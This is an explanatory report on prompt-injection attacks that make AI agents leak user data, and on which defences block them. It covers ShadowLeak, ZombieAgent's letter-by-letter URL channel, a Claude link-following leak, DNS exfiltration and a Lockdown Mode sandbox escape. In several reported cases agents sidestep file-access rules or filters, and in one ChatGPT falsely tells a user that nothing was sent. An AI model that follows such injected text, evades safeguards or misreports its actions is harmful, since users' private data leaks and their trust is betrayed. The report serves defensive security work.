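# Data theft by prompt-injected AI agents, and the evidence that it can be blocked

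## How an injected agent sends data out, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that predicts text piece by piece) with tools attached, such as a web browser, an email account, a file system or a command line. The user states a task in ordinary language and the model works towards it in a loop. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, ReAct, in which the model receives the user's goal and the latest result, picks one action, and sees the outcome before picking the next. The model only writes text. A separate program, the harness, reads that text and makes the web request or opens the file, so the model's choices always pass through ordinary software before they affect the outside world.

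In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The instructions can be in a web page, an email, a shared document or the output of another tool. They need no special format, and even a plain text file will do (Microsoft, 2025). White text on a white background hides them from a human reader, but the model can still read them. Exfiltration, which means sending data to someone who is not entitled to it, is among the most widely reported results.

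### Why a model takes data for instructions

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and comes from an analogy with SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison is misleading. Database engines handle commands and data separately, so programmers could prevent SQL injection by passing user input as parameters, which the engine never executes. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched web page as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), from which it predicts the next token.

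Developers label which parts of that text come from the user and which from a tool, and they train models to obey the user's text and use the tool's only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much these labels matter inside the model. They put identical passages under different labels and trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from the model's internal activity which label a passage carried. Since the passages were otherwise the same, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. They then put text written the way users write under the tool-output label. In four open models, the probes still assigned it to the user with a probability of 76% to 88%.

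The confusion also predicted theft. The same team took one fixed command to upload a secret file, framed it in 212 ways, planted it in web pages and sampled 1,000 runs. The agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the probes rated the command least user-like and 70% of the time when they rated it most user-like. The probed models had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, so applying this explanation to the largest commercial models is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

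David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges for them. The resulting advice is to limit what the program can do, because nobody can promise that it will never be fooled.

### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An agent with no private data has nothing to steal, and an attacker can't inject instructions if the agent never reads untrusted content. If the agent can't send data out, an injection can still spoil a summary or delete a file, but it can't leak the data.

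People often assemble the combination without noticing, by adding tools one at a time. A single tool can also be enough. A connector between agents and GitHub, the code-hosting site, could read public issue reports that anyone may file, open the user's private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts between 2023 and 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and Slack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Restricting that route takes the least away from the user, as Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Help* about ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits outgoing requests but does not prevent injections.

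### One theft from start to finish

In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming environment with a built-in agent. Willison describes each step in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*.

1. The agent reads the content. A web page posing as a guide to connecting with Oracle's business software carried the attacker's instructions in one-pixel type.
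2. It adopts the instruction. The hidden text dressed up the theft as a service that would draw a picture of the user's code, and Google's Gemini model set about using the service.
3. It collects the data. The model gathered code samples and went for the file that held the user's cloud credentials. Antigravity's file-reading tools refused, because a project setting put that file off limits. The model then printed the same file through the command line, where the rule did not apply.
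4. It issues the outgoing call. The model wrote the stolen data into a web address and had a browser component open it.
5. The data arrives. The browser component had a destination allow-list, a list of the only addresses to which traffic may go. Google's default list included webhook.site, a public service that records incoming requests for whoever set up the receiving page.

No data leaks until the agent makes an outgoing call. Antigravity had two limits that did not depend on the model's judgement, but both had gaps. The file rule applied to some tools but left another able to access the file, and the allow-list included an address that anyone on the internet can use.

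The outgoing call can take many other forms. An image can send data without any visible action. The agent's reply contains an image whose address holds the stolen text, and the browser contacts the attacker's server as soon as it displays the reply. Salesforce's AgentForce blocked images from untrusted sites, but its trusted list still contained a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers registered it and received customer data in their server logs. Superhuman, an email assistant, accepted images from docs.google.com, where a Google Form can store whatever data the image request carries. A link works the same way once the user clicks it.

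An injected agent with an email account can email data to the attacker. *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated office tasks for testing agents, includes an injected instruction to email out the user's personal details. An agent can also upload data to an attacker's account on a permitted service, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

Some channels carry very little data at a time. An agent can put data in a site name and send it out by looking up that name in DNS, the internet's directory system. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends sending lookups only to trusted servers. Microsoft notes that an agent can leak a single bit by calling a tool or not calling it, if the attacker can observe the effect. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used a similar method in the Claude chat application.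 Claude could not open addresses it had made up, a restriction similar to ChatGPT's rules on links, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a page for each letter, and Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing which links to follow. Anthropic has since removed Claude's ability to follow such links.

### Where each defence acts

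Enforcement means a check or limit applied outside the model, which the model's output cannot switch off. Only some of the usual defences meet that test.

| Defence | Where it acts | Does it count as enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| Training and system prompts | Inside the model, as it reads and decides | No |
| Classifiers | On incoming content or on a proposed action | Only if the verdict stops the action, and then with a miss rate |
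| Human approval | Between the proposed action and its execution | Yes, if the action cannot proceed without an answer |
| Tool permissions | In the harness, on which tools and arguments the agent may use | Yes, for the tools they cover |
| Network rules | At the edge of the system, on egress (traffic leaving it) | Yes |
| Sandboxes | In the operating system or a virtual machine, on files, programs and connections | Yes |

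Training has improved a great deal. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and attackers in a broader test by the firm Gray Swan succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 tries. But results in one setting are a poor guide to results in another. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots and found that indirect injection succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases across five configurations of OpenAI's GPT-6 models. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, model-level measures influence what an agent tends to do but don't limit what it is able to do.

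Classifiers have the same weakness, because they recognise patterns and an attacker can rephrase. Willison criticises commercial products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. He argues that 95% is a failing grade in web security, because the attacker keeps trying until an attack gets through.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, its programming agent, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. Approval also works only if a rejection blocks the action. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a review can record a rejection while the agent remains able to take the action, and that a warning in a prompt removes none of an agent's capabilities.

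Tool permissions only block actions that go through the tool. NVIDIA warns that the harness cannot monitor another program once the agent starts it, and attackers exploit this gap. Antigravity's file rule failed this way. An operating-system sandbox covers every program inside it, however it started. It can also keep secrets out, so that the agent cannot send them. Network rules limit where traffic can go. Some systems add content inspection, which checks outgoing data for secrets or suspicious patterns. Others use capability isolation, which splits the agent so that the part reading untrusted content has no access to secrets or outgoing tools.

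A stop of this kind does not depend on the model's decision. People sometimes loosely call it "physical", but the barrier is nearly always software (a proxy, an operating-system rule or a virtual machine), and software has bugs and bad default settings.

### Five ways a test run can end

To find out whether a barrier works, testers have to know what it was up against. An attempt is an outgoing action issued by the agent that would deliver protected data to the attacker if nothing stopped it. A run with a planted injection can then end in five ways:

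- No attempt. The agent met the injection and issued no such action.
- Blocked attempt. Enforcement stopped the attempt before any protected data reached the attacker.
- Attempt that failed for another reason. The upload timed out, say, or the agent made a mistake in the call.
- Completed exfiltration. Protected data reached the attacker, in whole or in part.
- Not evaluable. The run ended for an unrelated reason and so shows nothing about the defence.

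Many published figures give only the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker's goal was reached. This groups four of the five outcomes together. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the attacker never succeeded in one series of 20 injected runs against Claude Haiku, but in nine of those runs the model answered without calling any tool, so it never received the hidden text. That leaves zero successes in 11 runs. Even if the true success rate were 24%, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no successes in 11 runs.

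An agent can also score well by doing very little. *Render Before Reading* (2026) measured an attack success rate of zero against Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt, but in the transcripts the agent often put off vaguely worded financial requests altogether. The testers then added an instruction to act without asking for clarification. They also used a strict check, which requires the attacker's exact goal, and a relaxed one, which includes botched attempts such as a money transfer to the wrong account.

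Testers need proof that data reached the attacker and that the injection caused the leak. They often plant a canary, a fake secret that can be recognised if it leaks. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the record shows that the agent encountered the injection and achieved the attacker's goal because of it. Control runs also help establish the cause. In *Silent Egress* (2026), which counts attempts and blocks separately, 120 runs on harmless pages produced no request to the attacker's address.

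### One low figure, three different agents

Among the evaluable runs, the outcomes fit together in one line:

P(exfiltration) = P(attempt) × (1 − P(blocked or failed | attempt))

The last term is the share of attempts that enforcement stopped or that failed for another reason. To see why both factors matter, suppose testers run three agents 1,000 times each against the same injections.

| Agent | Attempts | Blocked | Failed otherwise | Completed | Rate |
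|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model, no barrier | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| Gullible model, strong barrier | 800 | 780 | 0 | 20 | 2% |
| Gullible and clumsy model, no barrier | 800 | 0 | 780 | 20 | 2% |

For the gullible model behind the barrier, the theft rate is 0.80 × (1 − 0.975) = 0.02. If an attacker finds a wording that fools any of these models 80% of the time, the cautious agent's rate rises from 2% to 80%, while the rate for the agent behind the barrier stays at 2%. If the attacker instead finds an unguarded route past the barrier, the rate for the agent behind it rises to 80% and the cautious agent's rate doesn't change. The clumsy agent's rate rises without any effort from the attacker once its maker ships a more competent model.

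In tests, injections often affect an agent's behaviour without achieving the attacker's goal. On a simulated discussion forum, Chow and colleagues found that injections influenced an undefended agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash in 52.8% of runs, but the attacker's goal was never reached. Influence is a looser measure than an attempt. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) measured attempts separately from successes in agents that operate a whole computer. Every agent attempted the attacker's task more often than it completed it, largely because the agents lacked the skill to finish. Attempt rates reached 92.5%. When tested on complete tasks, however, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the attacker's goal in 83% of cases.

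The first factor also depends on how good the attack is. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) strengthened the attacks in an older benchmark, WASP, because the originals no longer worked on recent models. It describes the 17% it then measured without a defence as a lower bound.

One way to avoid this problem is to take the model out of the test. *ceLLMate* (2025) tested a sandbox for browser agents with 12 scripts that carried out the attacker's goals directly, as a fully hijacked agent would. This sets P(attempt) to 1, so any attack that succeeds is a failure of the barrier. The sandbox blocked all 12, which is good evidence about those 12 routes on one website but no evidence about other routes.

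## ChatGPT: from rules on links to Lockdown Mode

Since 2023 OpenAI has repeatedly changed the rules on which web addresses ChatGPT may load, usually after outside researchers had got data past the existing rule. The rules all act on the last step of the theft, the outgoing request. They have become stricter over time, and the strictest is an optional setting that removes most live requests.

The oldest rule dealt with images that load when ChatGPT displays a reply. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported to OpenAI in early 2023 that these images could leak data. That December, the company added a check named url_safe, which decided whether an address was safe to load, but it did not explain how the check decided. Rehberger found several ways past it and reported them in October 2024, as he recounts in *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* on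 his blog, Embrace The Red. The security firm Tenable (2025) showed that url_safe also accepted the bing.com links that Bing uses in its search results, which forward the visitor to the real site. Anyone whose site Bing had indexed could therefore get an approved address that led to their own server.

These checks covered images in the reply. ChatGPT's agents could also open pages by themselves while working on a task, and researchers soon turned to that route.

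### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and files and then writes a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail. In June 2025, Zvika Babo and Gabi Nakibly of the security firm Radware found that a single email could make it leak the contents of the inbox. They describe the attack in *ShadowLeak*.

The attacker sends the victim an ordinary-looking email about a staff restructuring, with instructions for the agent hidden in its formatting. Later the user asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails. The agent reads the attacker's message along with a real one from the personnel department. It takes an employee's name and home address from the real one, puts them in a URL on the attacker's server, and opens that URL, without the user clicking or seeing anything.

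The researchers needed several rounds to get this far. When an email simply told the agent to send personal data to an outside address, the agent recognised the request as malicious and did not act on it. Presenting the request as the user's own wish failed too. In both cases the model itself prevented the theft, because the agent never tried to send the data.

Babo and Nakibly then asked the agent which tools it had, learned the name of the one that opens web pages, and told the agent to use it on their address. The agent now sometimes tried, but the request often failed, and they thought this was probably because of further restrictions on suspicious addresses. They then told the agent to retry, telling it that a bad connection had caused the failures. More requests got through, though some arrived without the personal data.

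Radware finally got the attack to work by having the agent convert the data into Base64, a standard way of rewriting any data as ordinary characters, on the pretext that this would protect it in transit. The attack then succeeded every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not give the number of runs.

Radware says the model did the encoding, so the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. If that is right, OpenAI was inspecting content in some way, and a trivial change of format defeated the inspection. But the researchers could observe the system only from outside, and they would have seen the same results if the model itself had avoided putting a readable name into a link but not an encoded one.

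ChatGPT resisted the attack only some of the time. Radware's advisory *ShadowLeak* (2025) reported that a simple instruction with a plain address worked roughly half the time, and that adding urgency and a more official-looking address raised the rate considerably. If an attacker sent five emails, each with an independent one-in-two chance of success, at least one would succeed 97% of the time.

The request left from OpenAI's servers and never passed through the victim's computer or their company's network. A company's own traffic filters and destination allow-list therefore could not have detected or blocked it, and only OpenAI was in a position to block it.

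Radware recommended stripping hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, though it admitted this is of limited use. It also recommended monitoring whether the agent's actions still fit the user's goal, but such monitoring is a classifier and will miss some attacks. Radware sells protection for AI agents, so it stands to gain from this advice.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and acknowledged it on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September.

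### ZombieAgent, and how much a choice of links can leak

OpenAI responded by restricting ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, even when told to add something. This blocks ShadowLeak, because that attack relied on the agent adding the stolen data to the address. Radware could not tell from the outside whether ordinary software compared the addresses or the model had learned to refuse.

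Babo got round the rule without breaking it, because ChatGPT never writes an address of its own. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, the attacker's email supplies finished addresses on one server, one for each letter, one for each digit and one for the space. ChatGPT finds the sensitive text, converts it to lower case and opens the matching address for each character in turn. Radware's example, the name Zvika Doe, takes nine requests, and the attacker reads the name from the server's log.

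The leak per request follows from the number of addresses on offer. Someone who sees which of V equally likely options was chosen learns log2(V) bits, so n requests reveal at most

leak = n × log2(V)

With 26 letters, 10 digits and the space, V is 37, so each request reveals log2(37), or about 5.2, bits. Nine requests reveal about 47 bits, enough to identify any one of the 130 trillion possible nine-character strings.

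ShadowLeak was far faster than spelling out data with 37 fixed addresses. A Base64 character holds 6 bits, so one request to an address containing a thousand of them delivers 6,000 bits. Sending the same amount with the fixed addresses would take about 1,150 requests. The ban on altering addresses therefore cut the rate roughly a thousandfold, which makes it much harder to steal a whole mailbox but only slightly harder to steal a name, a home address or a password.

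The attacker also sets V. With 4,096 prepared addresses, each request reveals 12 bits, so four requests are enough to leak the nine-character name. The formula gives zero only when V is 1, because the agent then has no choice between addresses. Even then, the attacker learns something if the agent can decide whether to open the address. A rule against building addresses therefore limits how fast data can leak but cannot stop the leak.

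Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the text. An "a" in the first position and an "a" in the fifth had different addresses. Ten positions need 260 addresses for the letters and another 100 for the digits, which a program can generate instantly.

The attack makes up for its low speed by persisting across conversations. ChatGPT's memory stores facts about the user between conversations, and OpenAI had tried to keep attackers out of it in two ways. A chat that used connectors (links to outside accounts such as Gmail) could not then use memory, and ChatGPT would not open an attacker's web address that came from memory.

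Babo found that the restriction worked in only one direction, because ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector. A file the user shared could also make ChatGPT write to memory. The demonstration file planted an instruction to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message, and to do what the attacker had written in it. The addresses then came from the email, which the rule about memory did not cover. A second planted instruction made ChatGPT save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, information from any conversation, including new ones, could leak.

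Radware also demonstrated how the attack could spread. ChatGPT spells out email addresses it finds in the inbox, with an extra character to mark where each one ends, and the attacker's server automatically sends the same hostile message to each address.

Radware reported ZombieAgent on 26 September 2025 and claimed a 100% success rate for an improved version three days later. Bugcrowd, the company that handles such reports for OpenAI, reproduced the attack on 30 September. The evidence is therefore stronger than for most vendor demonstrations, although Radware again did not say how many times it ran the attack. OpenAI released a fix on 16 December, 81 days after the report.

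### Only addresses that are already public

According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), after the December fix ChatGPT would no longer open a link from an email unless the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had typed it into the chat. Adrian Spânu and Thomas Shadwell of OpenAI set out the general rule on 28 January in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026).

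They first explain why they don't simply list trusted sites. Many respectable sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a link can start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's server, much as Tenable's bing.com links did. A strict list would also block many harmless pages, and people who see frequent warnings learn to click through them.

OpenAI therefore checks the exact address, not the site's reputation. A crawler with no access to users' conversations or accounts explores the web as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds on public pages. When an agent is about to load something automatically, ChatGPT looks up the address in that record. If it matches, the page or image loads. If it doesn't, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try a different website or warns the user, who decides whether to open the link, that it is unverified and may include information from the conversation.

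The reasoning is sound for secrets written into an address, because nobody can have written the user's secret into an address that was on the public web before the conversation and independently of it. ShadowLeak's address contained an employee's details, so it would not have matched any address the crawler had recorded. ZombieAgent's addresses would not have matched either, unless the attacker had first got the crawler to record them.

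Spânu and Shadwell promise only to prevent the agent "from quietly leaking user-specific data through the URL itself" when it fetches something. They do not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of hostile instructions. The word "quietly" also limits the promise, because a user who accepts the warning can still send the data. The post contains no measurements, such as how often attacks succeed under the rule or how many harmless addresses fail to match.

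OpenAI published the technical details in a paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. In his review, Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger called the rule a significant improvement and praised the company's openness, but he does not regard the problem as solved. The index check ensures that no address contains the secret, but the agent's choice between addresses can still depend on it. An attacker with 36 pages in the index, one for each letter and digit, can again steal data one character at a time, as ZombieAgent did. Rehberger pointed out that the owner of a larger blog probably has that many already. The attacker could also index thousands of pages and use the injected text to teach the model a code. Rehberger described the letter-by-letter trick in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges in its paper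 that it remains possible.

Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT could also keep a copy of each page it fetches for a few minutes, so that a repeat visit would not reach the attacker's server, or refuse to open the same address twice in one session. Either change would make it harder to send the same letter more than once.

If each of the 37 addresses could be used only once, a session could leak about 143 bits, or some 27 characters, because there are 37! possible orders in which to open them all. That limit would drop to 37 bits if the attacker couldn't see the order, only whether each page was visited. The one-use rule would not stop the name in Radware's example, which contains no character twice. An attacker who prepares separate addresses for each position, as Radware did, never needs to repeat one, though this takes more indexed pages, 333 for nine characters. Rehberger's proposals would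 make the attack more laborious, which is all he claimed for them.

He also worried that a company might have a good check but forget to use it everywhere. OpenAI's iPhone and Mac apps once lacked url_safe altogether, and a developer adding a feature may not know the check exists.

Rules on links also don't stop data from leaving by other routes. ChatGPT can run Python code in a sandbox to analyse data, and OpenAI had cut that sandbox off from the internet. *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) showed that direct connections failed but the sandbox could still make DNS lookups, which carried data to a server the security firm's researchers controlled.

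In that case, the injected text came from a prompt the user had copied from elsewhere, or from a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and share. In a demonstration, a GPT posing as a doctor sent out a patient's name and medical assessment. When asked, ChatGPT replied that the data had not been sent anywhere. The same channel let the researchers run commands inside the sandbox. OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it completed the fix on 20 February 2026.

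### The same leak in Claude

Anthropic had adopted a similar rule for Claude, and it failed in a similar way. When the company released its web-fetch tool to developers in September 2025, Claude could open only addresses that the user had supplied or that had appeared in earlier search or fetch results. Anthropic warned that some risk remained. Willison tried the tool in the consumer app and concluded that it could not be used to steal data, because Claude could not make up its own addresses.

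That conclusion held for the attack he had in mind, but Ayush Paul's letter-by-letter theft of July 2026 relied on the permission to follow links on fetched pages. Paul's site posed as a coffee shop and claimed that AI assistants had to identify their user. It showed this text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool, so a person checking the page would not have seen it. Willison (2026) explains that the site generated nested links as Claude followed them.

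This arrangement is easier for the attacker than ZombieAgent's because the site can produce a new page for every step. Each address can include all the letters chosen so far, so repeated letters and the order of arrival cause no trouble. The private data came from Claude's memory of past conversations, so the user did not need to have connected an email account. In *The Read-Only Lie*, a blogger who writes as dyb points out that the tool could only fetch pages, not submit anything. People tend to consider such a tool safe because it only reads, but every page request also sends the server the address of the page.

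Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links in this way. It paid Paul no reward because, it said, it had already found the problem internally. OpenAI's public-index rule would probably have stopped this version of the attack, since a crawler could not have recorded pages that did not exist until Claude requested them.

Anthropic's repaired rule depends on where an address came from, and OpenAI's depends on whether it was already public. Both leave the model some choice of which addresses to open. Claude may still open addresses from search results, so an attacker who could get enough pages to show up in its searches would in principle have a new set of addresses for spelling out stolen data. Developers who build on Claude can also restrict the tool to a list of named sites, but this works only if none of those sites can itself pass data on, a problem Anthropic had with its own Cowork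 product.

### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI announced a stricter approach, Lockdown Mode, on 13 February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It is an optional setting for people who handle sensitive data. OpenAI first offered it to organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, then extended it on 4 June to personal accounts, including free ones. The company described it as deterministic, meaning that the restrictions apply every time, regardless of the model's input or output.

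Hostile text can still reach ChatGPT through a stored web page or an uploaded file and distort an answer, as OpenAI states plainly, because the setting acts only on the ways out. According to the current help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting has these effects:

- Web browsing uses only cached content, meaning copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored.
- ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web.
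- Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites for the user, are off.
- Users cannot give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing window.
- ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, though it can work on files that the user uploads.

Cached browsing addresses the weakness that all the rules on links left open. Under the public-index rule, the attacker's server still receives a request whenever the agent opens one of its pages, so an injected agent can leak data through its choice of pages, for example by opening a different page for each letter. In Lockdown Mode, the agent reads pages from OpenAI's cache and no live request leaves the company's network, so the attacker can't see which pages it opened.

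| Rule on web addresses | What the agent can open | What one request can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None (Deep Research, June 2025) | Any address, including one it composes | Thousands of bits |
| No altered addresses (ChatGPT, by September 2025) | Any address exactly as supplied | log2 of the number supplied, 5.2 bits for 37 |
| Public index (ChatGPT, by January 2026) | Addresses the crawler has recorded, or the user has typed | log2 of the number of indexed pages the attacker can watch |
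| No composed addresses (Claude, until July 2026) | Addresses from the user or search, and links on fetched pages | log2 of the number of links on the page |
| Cached pages only (Lockdown Mode) | OpenAI's stored copies | Nothing, as no request reaches the site |

The zero in the last row follows from how the setting works, not from a test. It holds only if ChatGPT never makes a live request when the stored copy is missing. OpenAI's warning that results may be out of date or unavailable suggests that it never does. The tradeoff is that users may see outdated pages.

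The zero also covers only web browsing. Data can leave separately through apps, which connect ChatGPT to services such as email or file storage, and the protection there depends on the type of account. On personal and self-managed small business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and blocks apps from writing to them when that conflicts with its protections. When the setting reached these accounts in June, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026) reported that apps working from data already copied to OpenAI stayed available.

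In workspaces that an administrator manages, the setting does not switch apps off. The administrator chooses which ones to allow, and OpenAI sorts the options by risk:

- High risk: any reading or writing through an app that the organisation does not trust, and writing through a trusted app where outsiders might see the result. OpenAI recommends against allowing these.
- Medium risk: reading through trusted apps, writing through trusted apps where only trusted people can see the result, and searching sources that OpenAI has already indexed. OpenAI advises caution.

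Even reading through an untrusted app counts as high risk, because whoever runs the app receives each search query. Writing through a trusted app can leak data if the attacker can see the result, for example on a public page. Nothing on the current list counts as low risk. In June, Help Net Security described copied data as a lower risk because querying it triggers no live request, but OpenAI now rates administrator-managed indexes as medium risk and notes that they can still expose sensitive information. An organisation's protection therefore depends partly on an administrator correctly judging who can see what.

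Users of personal and self-managed business accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat by clicking a label next to the text box, and it stays on in their other chats. The model can't turn it off, so the setting still counts as enforcement. But an injected instruction could make ChatGPT tell the user that the task requires turning the mode off, and the protection would then depend on the user's judgement.

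Lockdown Mode also leaves memory and file uploads unchanged, and Radware had used those two features to make ZombieAgent persistent. If a hostile file saves an instruction to memory in a locked chat, the instruction might still be there when the user starts the next chat with Lockdown Mode off. OpenAI has not said whether anything prevents this.

Lockdown Mode does not apply to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so turning it on does not change what Codex can reach on the network. Codex has its own settings, which let developers turn internet access on or off, list permitted sites and restrict the kinds of request. OpenAI labels internet access in Codex "Elevated Risk".

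OpenAI writes that Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen", and names enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. Willison (2026) approved of the design because it targets the exfiltration leg of the trifecta with mechanisms that no AI model evaluates, so injected text cannot override them. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, defended the default, arguing that the loss of features is worthwhile only for people at elevated risk.

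### A tested way around Lockdown Mode

The only published attack on Lockdown Mode succeeded. Check Point announced on 5 November 2026 that its researcher Alexey Bukhteyev had extracted conversations from ChatGPT with the setting on. He did this through the preview that ChatGPT shows when it writes a web page for the user.

Because a web page contains code, OpenAI ran the preview inside a browser sandbox. The sandbox kept the page away from the user's ChatGPT session, and attempts to contact outside servers required the user's approval. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* explains that pop-up windows were the exception. OpenAI had intercepted the function that opens new windows in the previewed page, but the sandbox still allowed pop-ups and let them run outside it. Bukhteyev placed a second frame, a page within the page, inside the preview,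 and it had its own unmodified copy of the function. A window opened from that frame was free of the sandbox and of Lockdown Mode's restrictions, and its code could send the conversation to the attacker's server.

The victim had to chat with a custom GPT that the attacker had set up, or use a hostile prompt or shared chat. In a web browser, the user also had to open the preview, according to iXBT's *Личные данные пользователей ChatGPT могли утекать даже без их участия*. The older desktop program, ChatGPT Classic, did not require this, because its built-in browser opened windows without a click. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that talking to the attacker's GPT in that program was enough to leak the user's messages, with no sign on the screen. The attacker could also use the window to show a fake ChatGPT update or login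 page.

The attack got data out even though the restrictions on browsing, images and downloads all worked as designed. They did not cover the pop-up, which belonged to a part of the product that displays code and is separate from browsing. This supports Rehberger's point about adoption. On 18 September OpenAI fixed the flaw without changing the model, by removing the two sandbox permissions that had made the escape possible. Check Point's researchers then repeated the attack and confirmed that it no longer worked.

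The retest is good evidence about that one route, but nobody has published a count of the attempts Lockdown Mode has stopped. Check Point's earlier attack through DNS lookups shows why a count would be useful. OpenAI finished closing the DNS route a week after it announced Lockdown Mode. Because the mode still allows ChatGPT to analyze uploaded files, the attack may have worked with the mode on for some days. Check Point did not report testing this.

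Outside tests that find no leak in ChatGPT are hard to interpret for a related reason. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a secret did not leak in any of 48 valid trials on the ChatGPT product, but it leaked in up to 100% of trials when the testers used the model directly through OpenAI's programming interface. The testers could not see inside the product, so they did not say whether the model, a filter or a rule on addresses prevented the leaks.

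## Claude Code and Claude Cowork: leaks through an approved destination

Outside testers of ChatGPT often cannot tell which part of the product stopped a leak. Anthropic has internal access to its own products, and in May 2026 it published an account of which defences had worked in them and which had failed. Two of the most instructive failures were data thefts, one staged by Anthropic's own staff and one demonstrated by an outside firm. Anthropic writes that in both cases the data left by a permitted path and the model-level defences had nothing unusual to catch.

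The staged theft involved Claude Code, which runs on a programmer's computer and can read its files, run commands and use its network connection. The other case involved Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work that runs code inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

### A theft the user asked for

In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, playing the attacker in a controlled exercise, emailed a colleague a friendly request to run something in Claude Code, with a prompt ready to paste. Most of the prompt was routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The colleague ran it. In 25 tries of the same prompt, Claude completed the theft 24 times. With so few tries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%.

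The attacker's text reached Claude as the user's own message, so this was not indirect prompt injection. Even a model that could always tell the user's text from a web page's would have obeyed. Anthropic's classifiers had the same problem, because they check an action against what the user wants, and the user had asked for this one. Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have followed it too.

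That comparison is a little generous to the model, because a careful contractor might wonder why a set-up guide sends passwords to a stranger. Models sometimes refuse such requests too, as ChatGPT did when Radware's first emails contained instructions to send personal data to an outside address. But programmers have legitimate reasons to move credentials around, and Claude went ahead in 24 of 25 runs.

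Anthropic concludes that the only defenses that work in this situation are egress controls that block the outgoing request whatever the reason for it, and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach. The argument is sound, but Anthropic reports no rerun with either of them in place. It also doesn't say whether Claude Code's sandbox was running during the exercise, whether the colleague had to approve anything along the way, or what happened in the one run that failed.

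It would have been useful to repeat the 25 tries with one limit on at a time. With only the network limit on, Claude would presumably have tried to send the credentials about as often as before, and a log of refused connections would have shown how many attempts the limit stopped. If it had stopped 24 out of 24, the true share of attempts getting through would be below about 12%, at 95% confidence. That bound is too cautious for a fixed rule, which gives the same answer to the same request every time, but what Claude does after a refusal would still be uncertain.

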